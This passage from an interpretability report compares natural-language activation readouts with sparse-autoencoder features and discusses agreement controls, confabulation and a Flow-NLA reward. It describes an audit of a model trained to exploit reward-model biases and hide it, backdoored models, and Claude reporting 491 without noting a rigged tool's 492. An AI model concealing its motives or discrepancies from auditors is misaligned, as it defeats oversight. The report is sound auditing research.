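The SAE then encodes both h and h'. If S is the set of features active for h, and S' is the set for h', their overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either set:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

In an invented example, the SAE finds four features in the original activation: "start of assistant reply" (strength 63), "pets and veterinary care" (41), "poisoning and toxic substances" (29) and "cautious medical advice" (12). In the vector rebuilt from the text, it finds the first two and a new one, "dog breeds". The two sets share two of the five distinct features, so the overlap is 2/5.

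E probably comes from the terrier that the verbalizer made up. The absence of C is more puzzling, because the text says plainly that the dog has eaten something toxic. Apparently the reconstructor didn't produce enough of the right direction from this phrase. A person comparing the text with the labels would have counted poison as a clear match, so the two methods can give different answers for the same readouts.

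The overlap also counts all features equally, however strong they are. A and B account for 104 of the 145 units of strength in the original list, or 72%, compared with an overlap of 2/5. The overlap is also sensitive to thresholds. If D has a threshold of 10 and the reconstruction is 20% weaker in that direction, D's strength falls from 12 to 9.6 and it disappears from the list. It's better to report both the overlap and the share of strength, and to compare them with the values for a text about an unrelated chat, which will rarely be zero because some features are active in most chats.

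A text also can't be expected to cover every feature. *NLA v3* lets users add a trait, such as sycophancy or "yellow", to an activation before the verbalizer reads it. The trait typically appears in the text once the added vector is about 0.3 times as long as the activation. If an activation is the sum of perpendicular features, the squares of their strengths add up to its squared length, so at most 11 features can reach that threshold (1/0.3² ≈ 11.1). This is only a rough guide, because real features overlap and the figure of 0.3 comes from one demo with three traits, but it suggests comparing the text with the top ten or so features rather than all hundred.

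The most serious weakness is that h' isn't a real activation. An SAE is trained on vectors the model produces, and it may behave strangely on others. Suppose a vague text fits two activations equally well, (1, 0) and (0, 1). To minimize squared error, the reconstructor should output their average, (0.5, 0.5), which is about (0.71, 0.71) when rescaled to length 1. An SAE with one feature for each axis and thresholds of 0.3 will then activate both features, although each real activation has only one.

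One can partly check for this by comparing how well the SAE reconstructs h' and h. If it does much worse on h', its feature list for h' isn't reliable. The list can still be wrong when the error on h' is normal, since the SAE in the last example reconstructs the impossible average perfectly.

No one seems to have published a use of this comparison. In the nearest experiment, Lin and Chanin scored feature labels by passing each label through the reconstructor and measuring the cosine similarity between the result and the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad, and they suspect that the method has a conceptual error. Labels are much shorter than the texts the reconstructor was trained on, and a single direction is very different from a complete activation. The full comparison avoids both problems, but the failure is a good reason to test it on known cases before trusting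 it.

### Models that build text from features

Some systems combine the two ideas in one model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention work by Huang and colleagues in which an activation has to pass through a learned layer of sparse concepts before a language model answers questions about it. In simplified form:

$$x = \text{concepts}(h) \qquad \text{answer} = \text{decoder}(x,\ \text{question})$$

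The decoder receives x but not h, so it can't distinguish two activations that produce the same concepts with the same strengths. This restriction also makes its answers easier to trace. If an answer mentions poison, an auditor can look for a poison concept in x, remove it and ask again. If no such concept is active, the decoder may have inferred poison from "dog" and "grapes". An ordinary verbalizer has no intermediate list of concepts, so it's hard to tell which part of an activation led to a claim.

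The disadvantage is that the answer can't use anything the concept layer leaves out. An ordinary SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained, as reconstruction error, and in this kind of bottleneck the corresponding part never reaches the decoder. A separate NLA receives the direction of the whole activation, so it might mention something that the dictionary has no feature for.

SAEVerbalizer turns feature directions into short phrases. THU-KEG released it as a complete language model that anyone can run on their own server. Its phrases could replace the labels in a feature readout, but it describes each direction separately, without using the chat as context. The user would therefore get a list with better labels rather than a paragraph about the token.

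Someone could also build a bottleneck from an existing NLA and SAE by giving the NLA's verbalizer the SAE's reconstruction of an activation h instead of h itself. If the text for h mentions kidney damage and the text for the reconstruction doesn't, the SAE may have failed to reconstruct that information. This is untested, and the reconstructions would be unlike the vectors the verbalizer was trained on. Several samples of each text would be necessary, because the verbalizer could also omit kidney damage by chance.

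A system with a shared bottleneck can't replace a dual readout as a check. If the concept layer wrongly lists poison, the decoder will probably write about poison, so the text and the list will contain the same mistake. An NLA and an SAE trained separately can at least make different mistakes, though they may still share some.

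## How much agreement between the two readouts proves

Before anyone can say how often a text readout and a feature readout agree, they need a rule for when a feature supports a claim. A text readout makes claims, such as "the dog is a terrier", but a label such as "pets and veterinary care" is only a topic, which can't be true or false. One has to turn it into a statement first: the activation contains something about pets and veterinary care. Read this way, the labels of the active features can support a claim in three senses:

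- They entail the claim, so it can't be false if the labels are accurate.
- They are consistent with the claim, so nothing in them rules it out.
- They share the claim's theme, so at least one label is about the same subject.

The invented readout for the dog and the grapes has four labels: "start of assistant reply", "pets and veterinary care", "poisoning and toxic substances" and "cautious medical advice". Its text contains at least eight claims:

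| Claim | Labels entail it | Labels are consistent with it | Labels share its theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat is about a pet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner is worried | No | Yes | No |
| The pet is a small terrier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Something toxic is involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The poison is grapes or raisins | No | Yes | Yes |
| The reply will mention kidney damage | No | Yes | Yes |
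| The assistant's reply starts here | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The next word is "Yes" or "Grapes" | No | Yes | No |
| **Score** | **38%** | **100%** | **75%** |

The same two readouts therefore agree on 38%, 75% or 100% of claims, depending on the rule. The consistency rule is almost useless because topics rarely rule anything out. For example, these four labels are also consistent with the user living in Peru. The shared-theme rule accepts the claim about the terrier, which is false. The entailment rule rejects that claim, but it also rejects the one about grapes, which are in the chat. None of the rules can separate the two claims, because the labels contain no information about breeds or particular poisons.

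Loose rules for counting agreement are riskiest for claims about the model itself. Suppose a text readout describes the model as suspecting a test, and an active feature on the same theme is labeled "exam questions and benchmarks". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that an internal state that merely tracks benchmark formatting could pass Anthropic's checks for evaluation awareness just as well as a real suspicion. The label fits the formatting at least as well as the suspicion, so someone who counts it as support may be treating a formatting feature as evidence of what the model believes.

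### Anthropic's test of support

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seem to have published the only evaluation of this kind. At several points during training, they measured how well SAE features supported the verbalizer's texts, along with the texts' writing quality and rate of false claims about the context. They report "strong agreement" between features and texts, but say this agreement is hard to measure precisely because the texts' claims are often more specific than the broad concepts that features tend to capture.

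A broad feature label can't entail a narrower claim, so the strong agreement must come either from the texts' broad claims or from a looser matching rule than entailment. The same texts also made false claims about the context at a substantial rate throughout training. Both results would make sense if the features support a text's subject but have little bearing on its details. It's also hard to judge how strong the agreement is, because the discussion of this result doesn't include how well the texts would have matched unrelated features.

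One case study has a much more specific match. Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The text readouts suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and returned to it, and features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem. If the last two digits were arbitrary, a feature for a random ending would match about one time in a hundred, so this match is far better evidence than a shared theme. Still, anyone who can do the arithmetic could have guessed 491 from the problem alone.

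### The case for trusting agreement

The argument for trusting agreement goes roughly like this, with poison as the example:

1. The text is more likely to mention poison when the activation contains poison than when it doesn't.
2. The poison feature is more likely to be active when the activation contains poison than when it doesn't.
3. The two tools make their mistakes separately, so a false mention in the text doesn't make a false feature more likely.
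4. The text mentions poison and the feature is active.
5. So the activation probably contains poison.

The conclusion also requires that poison wasn't extremely unlikely to begin with. The assumption about the feature depends on its label, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that a label may predict well but capture only something correlated with what the feature does. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* similarly argues that the usual tests of features make it hard to separate the quality of a label from the interpretability of the feature. An agreement score has the same problem, and it also depends on the quality of the text readout.

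The assumption that the two readouts make separate mistakes has some support. An NLA's own reconstructor is a poor check on the verbalizer because the two trained together, whereas the SAE had no part in that training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) demonstrates the problem using synthetic stories and marketplace scenes where the true content of every activation is known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the verbalizer's texts. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. An SAE that trained separately can't have learned such a code either.

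### Where the mistakes overlap

The two tools can also make the same mistake because they read the same activation. If the model has misunderstood the chat, both may reflect the misunderstanding. In the earlier case where Claude treated an English-speaking user as Russian, a text and a feature could both have indicated a Russian speaker, which would have described the activation correctly but not the user. Agreement is therefore better evidence about what the activation contains than about the chat.

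Both tools are also trained to minimize a squared error, so both may leave out whatever contributes little to it. They may also learn the same associations. If nearly every training activation about a poisoned pet also involves a vet, the verbalizer may learn to add a vet automatically, and the SAE may learn one feature for the whole situation.

Language models also influence the wording of both readouts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions that the verbalizer started from. For sparse autoencoder features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely applicable pipeline in which language models both write and evaluate the labels. The two readouts can use different models. For one Gemma feature, Lin and Chanin compare the NLA's description with a label from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That's better than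 having Claude write both, but language models are trained on much of the same web text and may share some biases.

These habits would matter less if the verbalizer lost them during reinforcement learning. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested this by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on altered descriptions. In one version, every description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the texts within the first 100 of 780 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping reconstruction.

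In another version, Claude had to write false descriptions. The resulting NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, even though a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims as implausible. So training quickly removed a fixed phrase but kept false statements that varied with the activation in a way the reconstructor could use. A habit such as writing "reasoning" for any passage full of "therefore" also varies with the activation, so it might well survive training. If another language model has the same habit when it labels features, the two readouts will agree on "reasoning" and both be wrong. This was a small model with a small training set, and larger NLAs may behave differently.

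The overlap is most obvious when a verbalizer wrote the labels, as with Neuronpedia's option to describe a feature by passing its direction to the NLA. But a verbalizer can influence labels it didn't write. Lin and Chanin also use the NLA to score existing labels. The verbalizer describes the feature's direction, and the score is the similarity between numerical representations of this description and the label. They say this works okay, and slightly better with only the last paragraph of the description. If someone discarded the low-scoring labels, the rest would agree with the verbalizer partly because they were selected that way.

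Finally, the judge who compares the readouts can find agreement by luck. Suppose an irrelevant label has a 5% chance of seeming to fit a given claim. With 20 unrelated labels, the chance that at least one seems to fit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 labels, about the target number of active features for the larger Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, it is more than 99%. A long feature list can therefore seem to support almost any claim, especially if the judge counts a shared theme as a match.

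The texts also convey themes better than details. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the texts of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the text alone. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing the texts did little harm to the reconstruction, while hiding their content words ruined it, which suggests that the reconstruction relies on the general subject. If the texts are mostly reliable about the subject and the labels name subjects, the two can agree very often even if the details in the texts are wrong.

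### What a second readout adds to the probability

An example with invented numbers can show how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose 1,000 activations contain the concept of poison and 1,000 don't, and the text readout mentions poison for 600 of the first group and 200 of the second. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how often something happens when a claim is true divided by how often it happens when the claim is false, is 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

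The poison feature is active for 500 activations with poison and 250 without, so its likelihood ratio on its own is 2. What matters for agreement is how often it is active among the activations where the text already mentions poison:

| | With poison | Without poison | Probability of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mentions poison | 600 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Both report poison, separate mistakes | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
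| Both report poison, shared mistakes | 330 | 100 | 0.77 |

If the mistakes are separate, the feature is active for half of the 600 and a quarter of the 200. In the last row, the tools tend to be fooled by the same activations, so the feature is active for 55% of the 600 and 50% of the 200. Its likelihood ratio, given what the text already says, is then only 1.1. The general rule multiplies the odds:

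$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{ratio for the text} \times \text{ratio for the feature, given the text}$$

With prior odds of 1, the posterior odds are 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 if the two readouts make separate mistakes, a probability of 6/7 or 0.86. If they share mistakes, the posterior odds are 1 × 3 × 1.1 = 3.3, a probability of 3.3/4.3 or 0.77. The text alone gives 0.75, so a second readout that shares its mistakes adds almost nothing.

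The two readouts also agree more often when their mistakes overlap. Both then report poison for 430 activations, compared with 350 when their mistakes don't overlap. A high rate of agreement can therefore be a sign that the readouts make the same mistakes, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they do. Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for an NLA and an SAE.

The ratio also depends on the claim, and a feature that shares a claim's theme may not support its details. The "Pets and veterinary care" feature is presumably about as active for a terrier as for a labrador, so its ratio for "terrier" is close to 1, and it gives that claim no support beyond what it gives to "pet".

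Even with a ratio of 2, an average detail in the text readout may still be more likely false than true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, where a judge found 64% of the claims about themes plausible but only 24% of the claims about details. These rates are for claims the readout has already made, so only the feature's ratio still has to be applied. If the two readouts make mistakes independently, a ratio of 2 raises a theme from 64% to 78% and a detail from 24% to 39%. A ratio of 1.1 raises them to 66% and 26%. The figures are only a rough starting point because they concern the truth of claims about the input text, not the content of the activation.

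### Controls for an agreement score

A score of 75% means little until we know what the score would be if the readouts had nothing to do with each other. Here is what a set of controls might look like, again with invented numbers and with shared theme as the rule:

| Comparison | Claims with support |
|---|---|
| Text and features from the same token | 75% |
| Same text, features from another token in the chat | 68% |
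| Same text, features from an unrelated chat | 30% |
| Same text, random features | 12% |
| Guess from the chat alone, features from the original token | 74% |

Dingeto uses a similar control for reconstruction, measuring how close the reconstructions are to activations that belong to other texts. This *floor* then becomes the zero of the scale. The same correction works for agreement, where A is the real score and A₀ the floor:

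$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

With the unrelated chat as the floor, the adjusted score is (0.75 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.64. With another token from the same chat as the floor, it is only 0.22. Most of the agreement in this example comes from the subject of the chat, so it supports the claim that the chat is about a sick dog but isn't enough to support a claim about what the model represents at one token.

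There should be as many random features as real ones, and they should be about as common. Otherwise the control will consist mainly of rare, narrow features with odd labels, and almost any real list will beat it. An informal experiment on borrowing labels between models included a version of this control, comparing descriptions of features with descriptions of random directions, but it didn't test the readouts of a token in a chat.

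The guess from the chat alone is the most demanding control. A language model gets the chat up to the token being explained, but not the activation, and writes a description of the same length and style as the NLA's. If its descriptions match the features as well as the NLA's do, the agreement is no evidence that the NLA used anything beyond the chat. The NLA's text may still be correct, since an activation contains much of what the chat contains.

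The guesser will probably do well, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected a model with the full context to do well on their tests. In later work cited by Bazzani and Mossing, Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including NLAs, gave no better predictions than the transcript alone.

However, the choice of guesser can change the result. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests of hidden knowledge, Claude Opus 4.8 inferred much more from the documents than Qwen3-8B. So it makes sense to use both a copy of the target model and the strongest model available as guessers. Only the copy's guesses indicate whether the readouts contain something the target model couldn't have stated from the chat.

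Repeating the readouts shows how stable the score is. Several samples from one verbalizer help, but they aren't independent, since they come from the same network. The feature readout needs repeating too, with a different autoencoder. EleutherAI trained two TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, with different random starting values, and only about 53% of the features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so one can't dismiss them as noise. If features from one autoencoder support a claim but features from an equally good one don't, the support may be an accident of training.

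It's also better to mix the real feature lists with the controls and hide which is which, because a judge who knows which list belongs to a text may rate that list too generously. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's posture, and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

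Researchers have used several of these controls to test one tool at a time, but nobody appears to have published results using them to test agreement between an NLA and an SAE. The models with secret words would be convenient to start with. Torrielli and colleagues used them to answer the objection that a verbalizer might just rewrite the nearby text. With identical prompts, a guesser can't tell the "moon", "ship" and "snow" models apart. One could compare the text readout from the "moon" model with the features of all three models at the same token. If it matches the "moon" model's features much better, the subject of the chat can't explain the difference, because it is the same in every case.

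## What it means when the two readouts disagree

The invented readouts for the dog and the grapes disagree in three places. The text mentions kidney damage, but no feature label does. The feature "cautious medical advice" is active with a strength of 12, but the text doesn't mention caution. And the text calls the advice urgent, which seems to conflict with "cautious". A disagreement like this may mean that the text is wrong, that the feature list is wrong, or that neither is. Nobody seems to have published a procedure for finding out which, so the checks for these three cases were devised for this report, based on how the tools work.

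### A claim in the text that no feature supports

There are at least five possible reasons why the text mentions kidney damage and the feature list doesn't:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| A matching feature is active but has a bad label | The passages behind the strongest features |
| A matching feature is just below its threshold | The scores of inactive features |
| The dictionary has no such feature | The SAE's output on texts that are clearly about kidney damage |
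| The activation stores the information nonlinearly | A linear and a nonlinear classifier |
| The verbalizer made the claim up | Whether all the other checks come up empty |

The easiest check is to read the passages on which the feature is active. The feature labelled "poisoning and toxic substances" might be active mainly on texts about organ failure, in which case the two readouts would agree. Meng and colleagues warn that labels inferred from a feature's outward behaviour can be superficial.

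One could test whether the dictionary covers the concept by running the SAE on twenty short texts about kidney damage and twenty similar ones about broken legs. If some feature is active on nearly all the kidney texts and hardly any of the others, its absence from the dog chat counts against the claim. Otherwise, the lack of a kidney-damage feature in the chat isn't evidence either way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the gaps in SAE dictionaries as unpredictable, and another random seed might have produced a dictionary that includes the concept.

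A linear probe can test for the information without a dictionary. Training one takes a few hundred activations, all from the line break before the answer, some from chats where kidney damage is relevant and some from chats where it isn't. The two groups should otherwise be similar, or the probe may just learn to recognize chats about sick pets. If the probe works on new chats and detects kidney damage in the dog chat, the dictionary probably has a gap.

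A linear probe and an SAE can both miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model records that the user is joking by giving them the same sign. Jokes are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while serious messages are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four points correctly. A classifier that multiplies the two numbers gets all four right. An SAE has no direction to find for "joking", but a verbalizer could in principle report it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out.

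A nonlinear classifier can also infer information that the activation doesn't contain. Given an activation that contains only "dog" and "grapes", it could learn to answer "kidney damage" because that combination usually goes with kidney damage. The verbalizer can do the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a claim. It's therefore very hard to tell whether the activation stored the information nonlinearly or the verbalizer inferred it.

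### A strong feature that the text omits

The text has limited room, so omissions are normal, and a feature's strength roughly indicates how surprising its omission is. The four features in the example have strengths of 63, 41, 29 and 12. If their directions are perpendicular and nothing else contributes to the activation, their shares of its squared length are 60%, 25%, 13% and 2%. The text loses very little by leaving out "cautious medical advice", but if five samples all left out the pet, that would need an explanation.

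Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons the verbalizer's text might lack useful information. The activation may not contain it, training may not reward the verbalizer for reporting it, or the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet. If a feature is active but the activation doesn't contain what the feature's label describes, then the label is wrong, and the passages it was based on should show this.

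The reconstructor can help distinguish between the other two reasons. One could add the sentence "The reply gives cautious medical advice" to the text and measure whether the reconstruction moves closer to the original activation, then repeat the test with "The reply gives cautious legal advice" as a control. If only the medical sentence helps, the verbalizer omitted something that training would have rewarded, perhaps by chance or because it needed more training. If neither sentence helps, training would not have rewarded the verbalizer for mentioning caution.

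The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other techniques can detect it, and a verbalizer built from the model might have the same problem. They call this speculative and say it hasn't hindered their audits so far. Still, it is a good reason to investigate a strong feature that doesn't appear in any sample of the text.

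### Readouts that seem to contradict each other

The two readouts should rarely contradict each other, because most feature labels are topics, which are compatible with most text descriptions. "Urgent" and "cautious" are compatible, for example, since telling someone to call a vet immediately is both. The readouts would contradict each other if the text described the user as a vet and an active feature was labeled "questions from people without medical training". Then either the text or the label could be wrong.

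The two readouts may also disagree because each picks up a different part of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewards even numbers, and then a user message asking for an odd one. The text readouts suggested that the model was considering both kinds of answer and had not committed to either. If a text from such a token mentioned only even numbers and the strongest feature was "odd numbers", both readouts could be correct but incomplete. Sampling more texts and listing more features would probably resolve the conflict.

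Two other apparent conflicts are easy to rule out. A feature for deception may be active on a sentence that denies any deception, and reading the passages that activate the feature shows whether they include denials. The readouts may also describe different parts of the conversation, because the last paragraph of the text readout often predicts the next words, while a feature may reflect what the user has already written. A feature can therefore correctly indicate that the user is calm even when the text correctly predicts an alarmed reply.

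Sometimes a text contradicts itself. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. In the source passage, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The text gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then something ending in Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the text correctly identifies the topic as somebody's real name.

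### How often the text is wrong

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim from its output and compare it with the source. The source supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the source. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

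Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They produced texts for the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier texts repeated a claim from the final one. The effect may be partly because themes, which are more often right than details, probably also recur more. A verbalizer that tends to make a particular mistake can also repeat it in all ten texts.

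The researchers applied this rule when Claude reported 491 although a rigged tool had returned 492. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Since no such reference appeared earlier, the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

In a third test, which used the reconstructor, deleting a true claim from a text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These are average effects, and the results for individual passages were noisy, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim.

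*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows that a close reconstruction can be weak evidence for the individual claims in a text. For 40 chats, the study compared the reconstruction from each chat's own text with reconstructions from the texts of other chats. The chat's own text came closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons. A language model then changed a single claim in each text, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original text gave a closer reconstruction than the altered one only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is consistent with chance.

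The reconstructor was more sensitive to a change in wording than to a false claim. Altering one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

This test assumes that the NLA's original text is true, which is an important weakness. Lek and colleagues had a judge model compare texts from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA with their sources, and the sources didn't support 92.6% of the claims. Many of the altered texts may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and in those cases we shouldn't expect the original text to give a better reconstruction.

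The 92.6% doesn't measure how many claims are false about the activation. If a text about the dog mentions kidney damage, a strict judge may call this unsupported because the chat doesn't mention kidneys, even if the activation encodes that fact. Lek and colleagues count reasonable inferences as supported and leave out predictions about the next words, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

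A more serious limit is that all these tests cover only claims about the input, which a reader can check, and not claims about what the model thinks or wants. Lek and colleagues explicitly exclude claims about hidden computation. It seems sensible to trust themes and repetition for those claims too, but nobody has shown that a recurring claim about a motive is more likely to be true than one that appears once.

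### Why training doesn't remove false claims

Reinforcement learning soon removed the planted sentence about Carthage, a version of Cato's "Carthago delenda est", which suggests that the false claims aren't simply left over from the warm start. The researchers had chosen that sentence because nobody today wants to destroy Carthage, so its survival would have clearly shown that an NLA can attribute an opinion to a model that doesn't hold it.

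In a harder version of the experiment, Claude had to express a love of Carthage within the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of an unfinished list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the texts still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 texts mentioned it, one of them about Carthage College, and neither was affectionate.

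Training was much less effective against false descriptions. When the warm start used deliberately false descriptions, the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When it used normal descriptions, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for their Claude NLAs. The decline may be specific to small models or to this judge, which gave nonsensical claims a score of zero.

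One possible explanation is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Even when instructed to lie, Claude usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of the descriptions, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. In an informal test with the Gemma-3-12B NLA, removing the last paragraph damaged the reconstruction far more than removing the other two. So training may put the least constraint on what the text says about the wider context, which is often what a reader wants to know about.

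Lek and colleagues studied the reward itself by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the published method and testing them every 100 steps. The texts became more useful for answering questions about the source, but also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. An index combining these two problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model.

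A reward for reconstruction can favour false details. If the reconstructor responds to any full name in roughly the same way, an invented name like "Tracy Ellzell" indicates that the passage is about a person's name as well as the correct name would, so the reward does not penalize the verbalizer for inventing it.

The reward can also ignore true information. Suppose a text narrows the possible activations down to a group whose average is μ. If all vectors have length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is:

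$$\text{lowest average error} = 2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

The error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so the lowest possible error is 2. A text that correctly says "horizontal" halves the possibilities by ruling out up and down, but the average of right and left is also (0, 0), so the error is still 2.

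### What Flow-NLA changes

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives the text together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise:

$$x_t = a_t\,x + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

Here x is the activation after a fixed rescaling, ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of each goes into the mixture. The verbalizer receives a higher reward when its text makes the noise easier to remove, with the improvement summed over many noise levels.

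In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after undoing the scaling by a, is (0.55, 0.5). The noisy copy is then nearly as close to up as to right. At the noise level Lek and colleagues use for this illustration, the probability of "right" is about 51% without the text and about 96% with the word "horizontal". The text now earns a reward because it rules out up, which the noisy copy alone does not.

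The results for the three models are encouraging. The table gives the share of claims about the source that it contradicts or doesn't support:

| Model | Released NLA | Retrained with the old reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The texts remained about as useful as they were with the old reward. Classification accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification improved by 2.4 points for Gemma but worsened by 2 points for Qwen and 4 points for Apertus. Writing defects fell from 1.4–1.6 per text to 0.75–1.

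But even the best Flow-NLA produces more unsupported claims than supported ones. The new reward still has no term for truth, so a false detail can raise it by helping remove noise. Bazzani and Mossing address truth more directly with a short phase of training with a judge model, and the two methods might work well together. Lek and colleagues also caution that they relied on automated judges and that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

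### An audit in which the text found what the features missed

Sometimes the unsupported claim in the text is the important one. The best example is the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden motive. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that reward models are said to share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others are harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

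In an earlier version of this experiment, AI agents could identify the motive using an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE that had never been trained on those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the first SAE was little more than a search engine for incriminating training data, which would be of limited use in a real audit, where such data may be rare or nonexistent.

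They therefore trained both an NLA and an SAE on generic data only, at the same layer. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced this test. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, also had the NLA, the SAE, a search tool for the training data or some combination of these. It had to write a report on the root cause and as many odd behaviours as it could find.

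A report won if it established that the model knew its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the model likes chocolate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had first graded 22 by hand and adjusted the instructions until its grades agreed with theirs. A new clause in the instructions gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the previous grader had undervalued it. This seems reasonable, but it benefits a tool that puts such evidence into words.

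According to Anthropic's plain-language account, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditing agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read the NLA texts for the model's response. Some of these texts described the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases, most often at the token that introduces the assistant's turn.

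The SAE didn't reliably help in any combination. Its features reflected individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connects them. An SAE learns directions that are common in its training activations, and generic text contains plenty of recipes but presumably very little about biases in reward models. The verbalizer can combine words freely, so it doesn't need a ready-made direction for every idea.

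The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE because it began as a copy of the model under investigation. Its verbalizer's weights therefore already contained some knowledge of the Oxford paper, while the SAE had none.

How much an NLA helped depended on which training data agents could search. Agents that could search all of it won more often with an NLA than without one. But agents that could search only the pretraining data did well without an NLA, because they soon searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents. They did better than agents with access to everything, which mostly searched the later training stages. The NLAs mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found.

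### Why other unsupported claims don't become credible

The audit shows that a text can be right about something the feature list misses, but not how often this happens. At least 85% of the audits with an NLA and no training data failed, and the win rate doesn't count the false leads the texts produced. The successful agents could compare many texts and question the model, whereas a reader with a single dual readout has one unsupported claim. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

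The verbalizer's prior knowledge is a particular problem for explaining a single token. A verbalizer that retains information from the Oxford paper might mention reward models whenever an activation is about unexpected chocolate. The claim would be true of the model and useful to an auditor, but it might not describe that activation. The terms about reward models disappeared when the researchers used a later layer, which is some evidence that they did not come from memory alone, because memory would probably have produced them there too.

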